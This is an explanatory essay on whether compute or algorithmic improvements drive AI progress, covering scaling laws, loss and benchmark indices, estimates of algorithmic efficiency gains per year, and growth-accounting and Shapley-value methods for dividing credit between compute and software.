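# Algorithms, compute and full training runs as drivers of AI progress

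## How AI models improve and what the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) models improve because developers train them with more computing power (compute) and find better methods and data, which get more out of the same compute. Researchers often group methods and data together as software. Compute and software have both plainly mattered, and the dispute is over which matters more. It has sharpened because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. If better software alone can sustain progress, automated researchers could speed it up a great deal on existing chips. If software gains depend on ever more compute, the pace still depends on how fast people can build chips and data centres, and on how long it takes to train a model.

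OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT illustrate the two routes. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), describe GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2 mostly babbled, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code. OpenAI instead made ChatGPT by adjusting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to converse and giving it a simple interface.

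### From small experiments to release

Work on a frontier model, one at or near the best of its time, begins with many experiments. Researchers change the architecture (the layout of the neural network), the mix of training text or the settings of the training program. They train small models with each change and check whether it still helps as the models grow. All the compute used at this stage counts as experiment compute, including any used to generate synthetic data or train models that the company never releases.

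Next, in pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). A training program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the network predicts the next token better. In post-training, developers then shape the model for tasks, for instance by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Forethought observed in 2025 that post-training was still much shorter than pre-training but was growing longer and contributing more to what models can do. A full training run takes a frontier model from scratch through all of these training stages, after which the developer tests and releases it.

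Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Yet most spending on research and development compute goes to other work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion of such spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings.

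The figures cover only three companies and measure spending, not computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Still, "compute" includes both the training compute used to produce the finished model and the experiment compute used to decide how to make it, and an argument about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

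### Counting compute

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. For language models there is a handy approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the six comes from. To make a prediction the network needs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again.

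In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compare two DeepMind models trained with similar amounts of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the formula comes to about $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Chinchilla, which the team built to test a smaller model trained on more data, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The team treats the two amounts of compute as equal, and the difference is small enough to ignore. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

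The main change was in how the developers split compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase in compute into larger models, and most large models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens, in line with that advice. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. This is a very pure form of algorithmic progress, since it required no extra chips, only knowledge of how to divide the compute.

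### Loss and the scaling law

During pre-training, developers track the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a loss of 2 means the model gave the correct tokens a probability of about 14% on a geometric average.

As compute grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve. In its simple form, the one that OpenAI fitted in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the scaling law is

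$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

with $b$ negative. The constant $c$ is a floor: nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so some loss remains however large the model. OpenAI fitted this curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately, shortly after the run had started. That result matters later in the dispute, because it bears on how much a laboratory can learn from cheap experiments.

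A fuller version separates parameters from data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from a chart by Hoffmann and colleagues, whose own fitting program had stopped too early, and obtained

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, this formula gives a loss of about 1.97. With ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, the loss falls to about 1.92. That is a drop of less than 3%, but it closes about a third of the gap to the lowest loss the formula allows. The loss alone does not show whether such a drop makes a model slightly more useful or lets it do new kinds of work.

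The floor is hard to estimate, but the fitted curve depends on it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits published results for the Pythia family of models and finds that leaving the floor out changes the estimated exponent by nearly a factor of two. Any measure of progress that compares such curves is therefore also sensitive to how the floor is treated.

Each curve also describes only one recipe. Better software makes it possible to reach the same loss with less compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old recipe's compute would have to rise to match the new one. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain, and it lets researchers express hardware and software improvements in the same unit. Anson Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, warns that this picture oversimplifies by assuming that a new method gives the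 same gain at every scale.

### Benchmarks and the capabilities index

Loss works best for comparing models on the same text, split into the same tokens. It also measures only how well a model predicts text, and much of post-training aims at something else. So researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored from 0 to 100%. Benchmarks more directly test the abilities people care about, but a benchmark can't distinguish between the best models once they score near 100%, or between any models while they all score near zero.

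The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this. It combines 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's description into one score per model, with a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out and that resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. The statistical model gives each AI model a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and fits them all together so that

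$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one.

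The scale is arbitrary because Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scored other models relative to them. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and even those need careful interpretation. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, so linear growth in the index meant exponential growth in task length. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can tune models to benchmarks, which would inflate the scores.

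The ECI is calculated only from benchmark results, without assumptions about compute or release date. This makes it useful in the dispute over compute and software, because researchers can compare it with training compute without having assumed a relationship between the two. For the same reason, a rise in the ECI does not identify its cause.

### Three claims in one question

People who say that compute or algorithms dominate AI progress may be answering any of three questions: how much of the improvement so far came from each, what would happen to progress if one stopped growing while the other continued, or which will limit the pace of progress once AI systems do the research. The answers can differ, as a hypothetical laboratory can show.

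Over four years the laboratory raises its training compute tenfold. Its researchers also find a new architecture, and the old one would need 100 times as much compute to match it at the new scale. Effective compute has therefore grown by a factor of 1,000. Software accounts for two of those three factors of ten, so it is credited with most of the growth.

But suppose the new architecture helps mainly in large runs. If compute had stayed flat, the laboratory would have finished with only 4 times its original effective compute, compared with 10 times if compute had grown and the researchers had found nothing. Progress then depended more on the growth of compute, even though research was given the larger share of the credit.

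Now suppose the laboratory automates its research. Its staff used to produce 20 ideas worth testing each month, and its experiment cluster could test 100. The automated researchers produce 600, but the cluster can still test only 100. If progress is proportional to the number of ideas tested, the pace rises fivefold and no further. Experiment compute, which was never scarce before, now limits the pace. But if the automated researchers learn to run each test on a sixth of the compute, the cluster can test all 600 and the pace rises thirtyfold. Four years of records from this laboratory would not be enough to predict which of these happens.

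The claims are easy to confuse in the case of GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. That seems to support crediting software for more of the progress. It is much weaker evidence that software can keep improving without more compute, because OpenAI's total compute was growing fast, and nobody has seen what a frontier laboratory does on a frozen compute budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024. OpenAI's commitment for 2026 is about $50 billion, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple the 2025 budget, implying about $17 billion for 2025.

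### Who leans which way

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the classic argument for compute, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and argues that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin. His main example is chess. Many researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the system that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go about twenty years later, and similar ones in speech recognition and computer vision. In his account, built-in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off and an approach that scales with computation overtakes it.

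Sutton's argument leaves an important role for algorithms. Search and learning are themselves algorithms, and he argues that the ones worth having are those that keep improving as computation grows. He also assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper, and that over slightly more than the length of a research project "massively more computation inevitably becomes available". The newer debate removes this assumption. Sutton does not address what happens when very many capable researchers work on a fixed stock of chips.

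Ho guesses that compute bottlenecks will be strong, though he also believes that software has been improving very fast. His position shows that the pace of software progress is a separate question from what deserves credit for it. He worries that much of the improvement may come from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. In that case, software seemed to improve quickly partly because training compute was growing quickly. He also cites Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, on the point that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. Ho allows that gains from better data might not depend on the size of the training run in the same way, and he says there is a lot of room for disagreement.

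Eth and Davidson lean toward the opposite view. They argue that if AI systems took over all of AI research while the stock of hardware stayed fixed, progress could plausibly keep accelerating through software alone, with each generation of AI systems making the next one better or able to run on less compute. Forethought treats compute as a serious objection. Eth and Davidson grant that growing hardware may have been what made past software gains possible, and that months-long training runs could slow everything down. They reply that efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, that small experiments can replace some large ones, and that developers could use part of each gain to finish training runs sooner.

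Both sides accept that software has improved quickly and that a fixed stock of chips would hinder progress. They disagree about how far well-designed small experiments can replace large ones, and how much of the past improvement would have happened without the growth in compute. Neither side is very sure. Eth and Davidson call accelerating progress on fixed hardware "at least decently likely" and say that nobody can be confident either way. Ho, who is more sceptical, still gives roughly a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year once AI research is automated.

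## Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Both sides of the dispute need to know how fast software has been improving. Researchers who have tried to measure this for language models mostly find that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 3 and 20 each year. These factors compound, so over six years the low estimate implies a reduction of about 700-fold and the high estimate one of 64 million-fold.

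### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

If an old method needs $C_{\text{old}}$ FLOP to reach a given level of performance and a new method needs $C_{\text{new}}$, the compute-equivalent gain is $C_{\text{old}}/C_{\text{new}}$, and the effective compute of the new run is $C_{\text{old}}$. Both numbers depend on which old method is the baseline.

For example, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between parameters and data cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time, compared with the division that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. A laboratory that spent $10^{24}$ FLOP using Chinchilla's division therefore had an effective compute of 2 to 4 times $10^{24}$ FLOP relative to the Kaplan division.

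If the gain grows by a factor $g$ each year, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every

$$T = \frac{12}{\log_2 g} \text{ months}$$

For $g = 3$ this gives 7.6 months, which is why people use "3 times a year" and "halving about every 8 months" interchangeably. Ten times a year is a halving every 3.6 months, and 20 times a year is one every 2.8 months. At these speeds, shortening the halving time by less than a month doubles the yearly factor.

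### Retraining newer methods to an old score

The most direct method is to train newer models until they match an old result and count the compute used. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off a wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They then trained newer networks and recorded how many passes through the photographs each one took to reach the same score. To get the compute, they multiplied the number of passes by the number of photographs and the operations per photograph.

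EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to train to the same accuracy. It took 22 times fewer passes through the training data, and each pass took half as many operations. Over about seven years, the compute needed halved every 16 months, which means efficiency improved roughly 1.7 times a year.

An advantage of this method is that the researchers run the training themselves, so they don't have to guess how much compute anyone else used. But some training choices strongly affected the measured gain. AlexNet had come within 0.3 percentage points of its final score after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Many of the newer networks first reached the target at exactly the 31st pass, because that was when the training program lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters).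 Lowering the rate more smoothly often raised the measured efficiency by another factor of 2 to 4.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes better software look unimportant, because an early model can reach it with a little more compute. A hard enough target makes software look responsible for nearly all the progress, because no realistic amount of compute would get the early model there. Estimates also vary by task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for the same performance fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months.

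They also thought that 44-fold probably understated progress in image recognition, because the measurement starts only once somebody has reached the capability and so leaves out the advances that made it possible. Their example is DQN, an early game-playing program. Nobody was going to scale it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, but doing so could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

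Hernandez and Brown define effective compute with a thought experiment. They imagine scaling up the models of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but no new ideas, until those models match the models of 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over that period and algorithmic efficiency grew 25-fold, so they estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They call this part of the paper speculative.

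### Lines on a graph

Retraining frontier language models this way would cost far too much, so researchers work from records of models that already exist. One approach, which Anson Ho calls "lines on a graph" in his essay for Epoch AI, has four steps:

1. Pick a level of capability and find the first model that reached it.
2. Find each later model that reached it with less training compute than any model before.
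3. Plot the compute of these models, on a logarithmic scale, against their release dates, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly factor.
4. Repeat for other levels and average the results.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. It used Epoch AI's compute estimates and capability scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median across capability levels was 16× a year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement was nearly 60×. Taking other research into account, Scher settled on 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

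The slopes of the individual lines ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 and ends less than seven months later. About a week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band and, by Epoch AI's estimate, had used far less compute. The two companies differed in how efficiently they used compute; as Scher acknowledges, nobody had improved the state of the art by an order of magnitude in that week.

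One critic suspected that the whole result came from two models that had used a lot of compute for their ability, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16, but the weighted average dropped from 57 to 44. The critic conceded that the two models weren't the main cause. Still, the median is safer to rely on than the weighted average, which changed so much when two models were removed.

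Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 40 per year. However, Scher picked the pair partly because both were close to the most efficient models of their time. The newer model also writes out long reasoning before it answers, which makes it more expensive to run than the older one despite its smaller size. Some of the compute saved in training is therefore used when the model runs.

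### Adding a time trend to a scaling law

The other approach to existing models is to write down an equation that relates performance to compute and time, and fit all the data at once. Ho and colleagues began with the scaling law for parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$ and let both terms shrink as the years pass:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_y t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_y t}$$

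Here $t$ is the time in years since a reference date. A model from a later year gets a lower loss from the same $N$ and $D$, as though it had more of each. The number of "effective" parameters doubles every $T_N = (\alpha/\alpha_y)\ln 2$ years, and effective data every $T_D = (\beta/\beta_y)\ln 2$ years. Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two growth rates add, and the doubling time for effective compute is

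$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}$$

The team collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published or measured losses on standard collections of text. They estimated $T_C$ at 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. They also tried around 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten that predicted best gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Their preferred version leaves out the floor on the loss because the data determine it poorly, but they report that including it hardly changes the doubling time.

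Adding one term to the same equation gives the compute-equivalent gain of a single invention. For the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models since 2017, the estimated gain is a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The team predicted the loss of a transformer and of an older design of the same size, then calculated how much compute would make up the difference. The transformer's gain equals nearly two years of progress at the rate they measured.

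Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues are cautious about this number because their data contain no direct comparison showing a gain even half as large. They wouldn't expect to find one, because nobody used enormous amounts of compute to train the language models of 2014. The figure therefore comes from the equation rather than from direct observation.

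This study covers only text prediction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also led, uses the capability scores behind the ECI instead, on an earlier scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For each model $m$ it assumes

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

where $C_m$ is capability and $F_m$ is training compute. The slope $k$ measures how much capability extra compute buys, and $b_m$ measures the quality of the software.

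The team first estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation the models share a recipe and differ in size, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The average was 0.168. Using this slope, they worked out $b_m$ for all the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The yearly saving in compute is then

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

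The estimate is very sensitive to $k$, which appears inside an exponential and comes from only 12 models. The slope from Llama 2 (0.20) gives an estimate of 4× per year. The slope from Llama 3.1 (0.12) gives 20× per year, because if compute adds less capability, software must have added more. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but found no good reason to exclude it.

They also tried using every model with a compute estimate. Fitting $k$ across all of them gave only 2.7 times a year, but this approach is biased because models with more compute also tend to have better software, and the fit attributes the effects of both to compute. A regression on compute and release date together gave 20 times a year. Drawing lines on a graph with the same capability scores gave a median of 10, with individual lines ranging from 2 to 400. So estimates from a single dataset range from about 3 to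 20 depending on the method, and reasonable people could choose different methods.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure performance by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans need for the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a 1% increase in training compute was associated with a horizon about 0.45% longer.

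A rough version of their calculation starts with the horizon, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. That growth required effective compute to rise by a factor of about $3.3^{1/0.454} \approx 14$ a year. Training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, which leaves a factor of about 3 for software. Their fit gives 3.5, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. The time horizon means more in practice than loss does, and it captures some of the effect of post-training. But the estimate rests on only two model families, one of which is Llama 3.1, which gave the odd result above.

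### The estimates side by side

Ho's own best guess, in the essay for Epoch AI, is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. He adds that this estimate might change from day to day.

| Source | Method | Times a year | Interval or range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (image recognition) | Retraining | 1.7 | none given | 16 months |
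| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law with time trend | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) | 8.4 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon and compute | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95%) | 6.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Capability and compute | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) | 4.6 months |
| The same, direct observation | Lines on a graph | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 (across lines) | 3.6 months |
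| The same, regression | Compute and release date | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) | 2.8 months |
| Scher, measured | Lines on a graph | 16 (median) | 2 to 30,000 (across lines) | 3 months |
| Scher, overall view | Judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) | 2.8 months |
| Ho's essay | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 3.6 months |

The interval for Ho and colleagues is converted from the one in their paper. In his later essay, Ho gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the same study, recalculated with updated data.

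Some people find the lower numbers convincing because several sources give similar figures, but those sources don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, lists three. The first is the 8-month halving time, which concerns pre-training on text. The second is a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third is about 3 times a year, which Gundlach and colleagues estimated from the falling price of running models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

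A simpler check compares two models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Ho uses the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match the newer model. The estimate is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as much, which is an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

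Even this comparison is imperfect. The GPT models used to set the exchange rate also differ in their software, so the rate already includes some of the progress it should help to measure, which would make the estimate too low. On the other hand, gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, and OpenAI may have trained it on the outputs of a larger model.

### Why the intervals are so wide

Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure partly because few models have a known release date, a known training compute and a score that is comparable across years. With so few data points, chance differences between models can produce implausible trends. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models would give a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or a gain of more than 200 million times a year.

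Leading companies also keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it. Random errors in these estimates don't cancel out in the lines-on-a-graph method, because it picks the model that seems to have used the least compute, and a model whose compute is underestimated is more likely to be picked. An early version of Scher's analysis gave efficiency gains of about 200 times a year, until Scher found mistaken compute estimates for a couple of models. The figures also leave out most post-training compute. Scher thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of models in the data, but for some, such as Grok 4, it used a large amount.

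Benchmark tuning could also make newer models look more efficient than they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests this by comparing scores on benchmarks that frontier companies had publicly reported with scores on benchmarks that none of them had. Models did slightly better on the reported ones, by the equivalent of two or three months of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the test can't detect tuning that raises scores on both groups, and Ho still thinks benchmark tuning calls for slightly more scepticism about fast progress.

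Parker Whitfill, who also worked on the time-horizon estimate, raises the most damaging objection. The 2024 scaling-law study assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. That is plainly false, and Whitfill argues that it could bias the result substantially in either direction. Ho says the true growth rate could be as much as 9 times slower than his paper's estimate. If he means the logarithmic growth rate, a halving time of 8 months would become 6 years.

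A made-up example shows how the error could arise. Suppose that training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and software improves by a factor of 3, so effective compute grows by a factor of 12. Suppose also that laboratories with smaller budgets have better software. One has a tenth of its rival's compute but software 3 times as good, so the rival's effective compute is only 3.3 times larger. An analyst who assumes their software is equally good sees that ten times the compute produces only a modest improvement, and concludes that compute is about half as useful as it really is (on a logarithmic scale). To explain how fast capabilities have risen, the analyst then needs effective compute to have grown by a factor of about 115 each year. Dividing by the known fourfold growth in compute, the analyst estimates that software improves by a factor of 29 each year instead of 3. If the richest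 laboratories also have the best software, the analyst underestimates software progress instead.

Estimating the value of compute within a single family of models largely avoids this problem, since the software is the same throughout. The *Rosetta Stone* study's main method and Whitfill and colleagues both do this, and still find gains of 6 and 3.5 times a year, respectively. However, this approach leaves very few models to work with. Ho argues that it would be a strange coincidence if several different approaches all pointed to gains of several times a year and were all wrong. But the approaches are less independent than this implies, because most of them take their compute figures from Epoch AI and two rely on Llama 3.1. Gains of several times a year still seem likely, but the data do not show whether the figure is closer to 3 or to 20.

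### Catching up and reaching something new

Part of the spread comes from mixing two quantities. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls, from frontier progress, which is how quickly better software improves the best capabilities achievable with a given amount of compute.

The spread of AI depends on catch-up. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP. If the compute needed to reproduce it falls by a factor of 20 each year, a developer could do so two years later with $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which many more organisations could afford. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, the developer would still need about $10^{25}$ FLOP.

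Catching up is likely to be faster than leading. Followers know the goal is achievable, may learn how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The leader they are catching up with may also have been inefficient. Scher's critic suggested keeping separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and with GPT, Claude or Gemini, since an average across both groups might not describe either one accurately.

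Scher and the critic made similar forecasts about catch-up itself. In September 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, with an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with a twentieth of that compute. The critic's central forecast was about a thirteenth, but the critic added that this test would probably exaggerate catch-up progress as the critic understood it.

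To judge whether automated research could keep AI improving on a fixed stock of chips, we need to measure progress at the frontier, which is much harder to observe. Measuring it directly would mean scaling an old method up to today's capabilities, an experiment that Hernandez and Brown could only imagine. Researchers can instead look at how much capability rises over time at the same level of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts this rise at about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart. Comparing models of similar compute directly gave a median of 0.4.

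The figure of 0.3 is the catch-up estimate of 6 times a year expressed in different units, since $0.168 \times \ln 6 \approx 0.3$. This conversion holds only if better software saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs and large ones. The team had too few models to test this assumption. If it is wrong, fast catch-up is much weaker evidence of how far software could advance the frontier without more compute.

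## Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

An estimate of how fast software improves can be turned into a share of the credit by growth accounting, a method that economists use to divide a country's growth among labour, capital and technology. Since effective compute is training compute $C$ times software efficiency $A$, its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log C_{\text{eff}} = \log C + \log A$$

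If training compute grows by a factor $g_C$ each year and efficiency by a factor $g_A$, the share that belongs to compute is

$$s_C = \frac{\ln g_C}{\ln g_C + \ln g_A}$$

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If software improves threefold a year, compute gets about 59% of the credit. If software improves tenfold a year, compute gets about 41%. The two get equal credit if software also improves fivefold a year, which is well inside the range of serious estimates, so people who agree on the facts about chips can still disagree about which input did more.

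The growth of compute looks much better known. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year, which moves the shares by only a few percentage points. But this figure tracks the models that were among the five largest when they came out, and the largest models haven't always been the best. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its training compute. That is growth of at most 1.55 times a year, and it changes the division a great deal:

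| Software gain per year | Compute's share if training compute grows 5× a year | Compute's share if it grows 1.55× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 70% | 39% |
| 3× | 59% | 29% |
| 5× | 50% | 21% |
| 10× | 41% | 16% |
| 20× | 35% | 13% |
| 50× | 29% | 10% |

An error in the growth of compute can also cause an opposite error in software progress, because some estimates of software progress are what remains after subtracting compute. Whitfill and colleagues used this method. In a rough version of their calculation, effective compute grew about 14-fold a year. If training compute grew 5-fold a year, software accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8, and compute gets 61% of the credit. If it grew only 1.55-fold, software accounts for a factor of 9, and compute gets 17%.

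There is very little data on the training compute of the newest models. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year before, as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. On the trend of 5 times a year, the largest run of mid-2026 should have used about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, but Epoch AI had no estimate for any 2026 model that would confirm or refute this. Using some of the older estimates would be circular. For example, Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores, so that estimate can't be used to work out how much compute contributed to benchmark scores.

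### Averaging over the order of events

Growth accounting divides credit for growth in effective compute, which matters only as a means to better performance. An analyst may prefer to divide credit for the improvement in performance itself, but then each input's share can depend on which input the calculation changes first.

Suppose a model scores 20 points on a test. More compute alone would raise the score to 40, better algorithms alone would raise it to 30, and the two together raise it to 70. If the compute comes first, it adds 20 points and the algorithms add the other 30. If the algorithms come first, they add 10 points and the compute adds 40. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work, takes the average over all the orders. With two inputs, and $v$ standing for the score with the listed improvements in place, compute gets

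$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(C) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(C,A) - v(A)\big]$$

Here compute gets the average of 20 and 40, or 30 of the 50 points. Algorithms get the other 20, so the split is 60% compute and 40% algorithms.

The calculation needs scores for combinations that may never have existed, such as the old algorithm with the new compute. In some fields researchers can run these combinations. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. Nobody has trained a 2014 language model with 2023 compute, so researchers have to estimate the missing scores from a fitted equation.

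Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI applied Shapley values to about a hundred image-recognition models. They attributed roughly 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to larger datasets. These figures are averages over pairs of models, and the share for algorithms ranged from 25% to 70%, according to Ho and colleagues' account of the study.

For language models, Ho and colleagues first did the growth accounting. Between 2014 and 2023 training compute grew about a million-fold, while software improved by the equivalent of about 22,000-fold. Compute's share of the logarithm is then 58%. They also calculated Shapley values for the fall in perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. Here scaling, meaning more parameters and more data, took between 60% and 95% of the credit depending on the pair of models:

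| From | To | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM, an improved recurrent network (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

The share for algorithms is smaller for the later pairs. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer. They think it more likely that the share fell because spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved, especially around 2018 and 2019, which can happen even when algorithmic progress is steady or rising.

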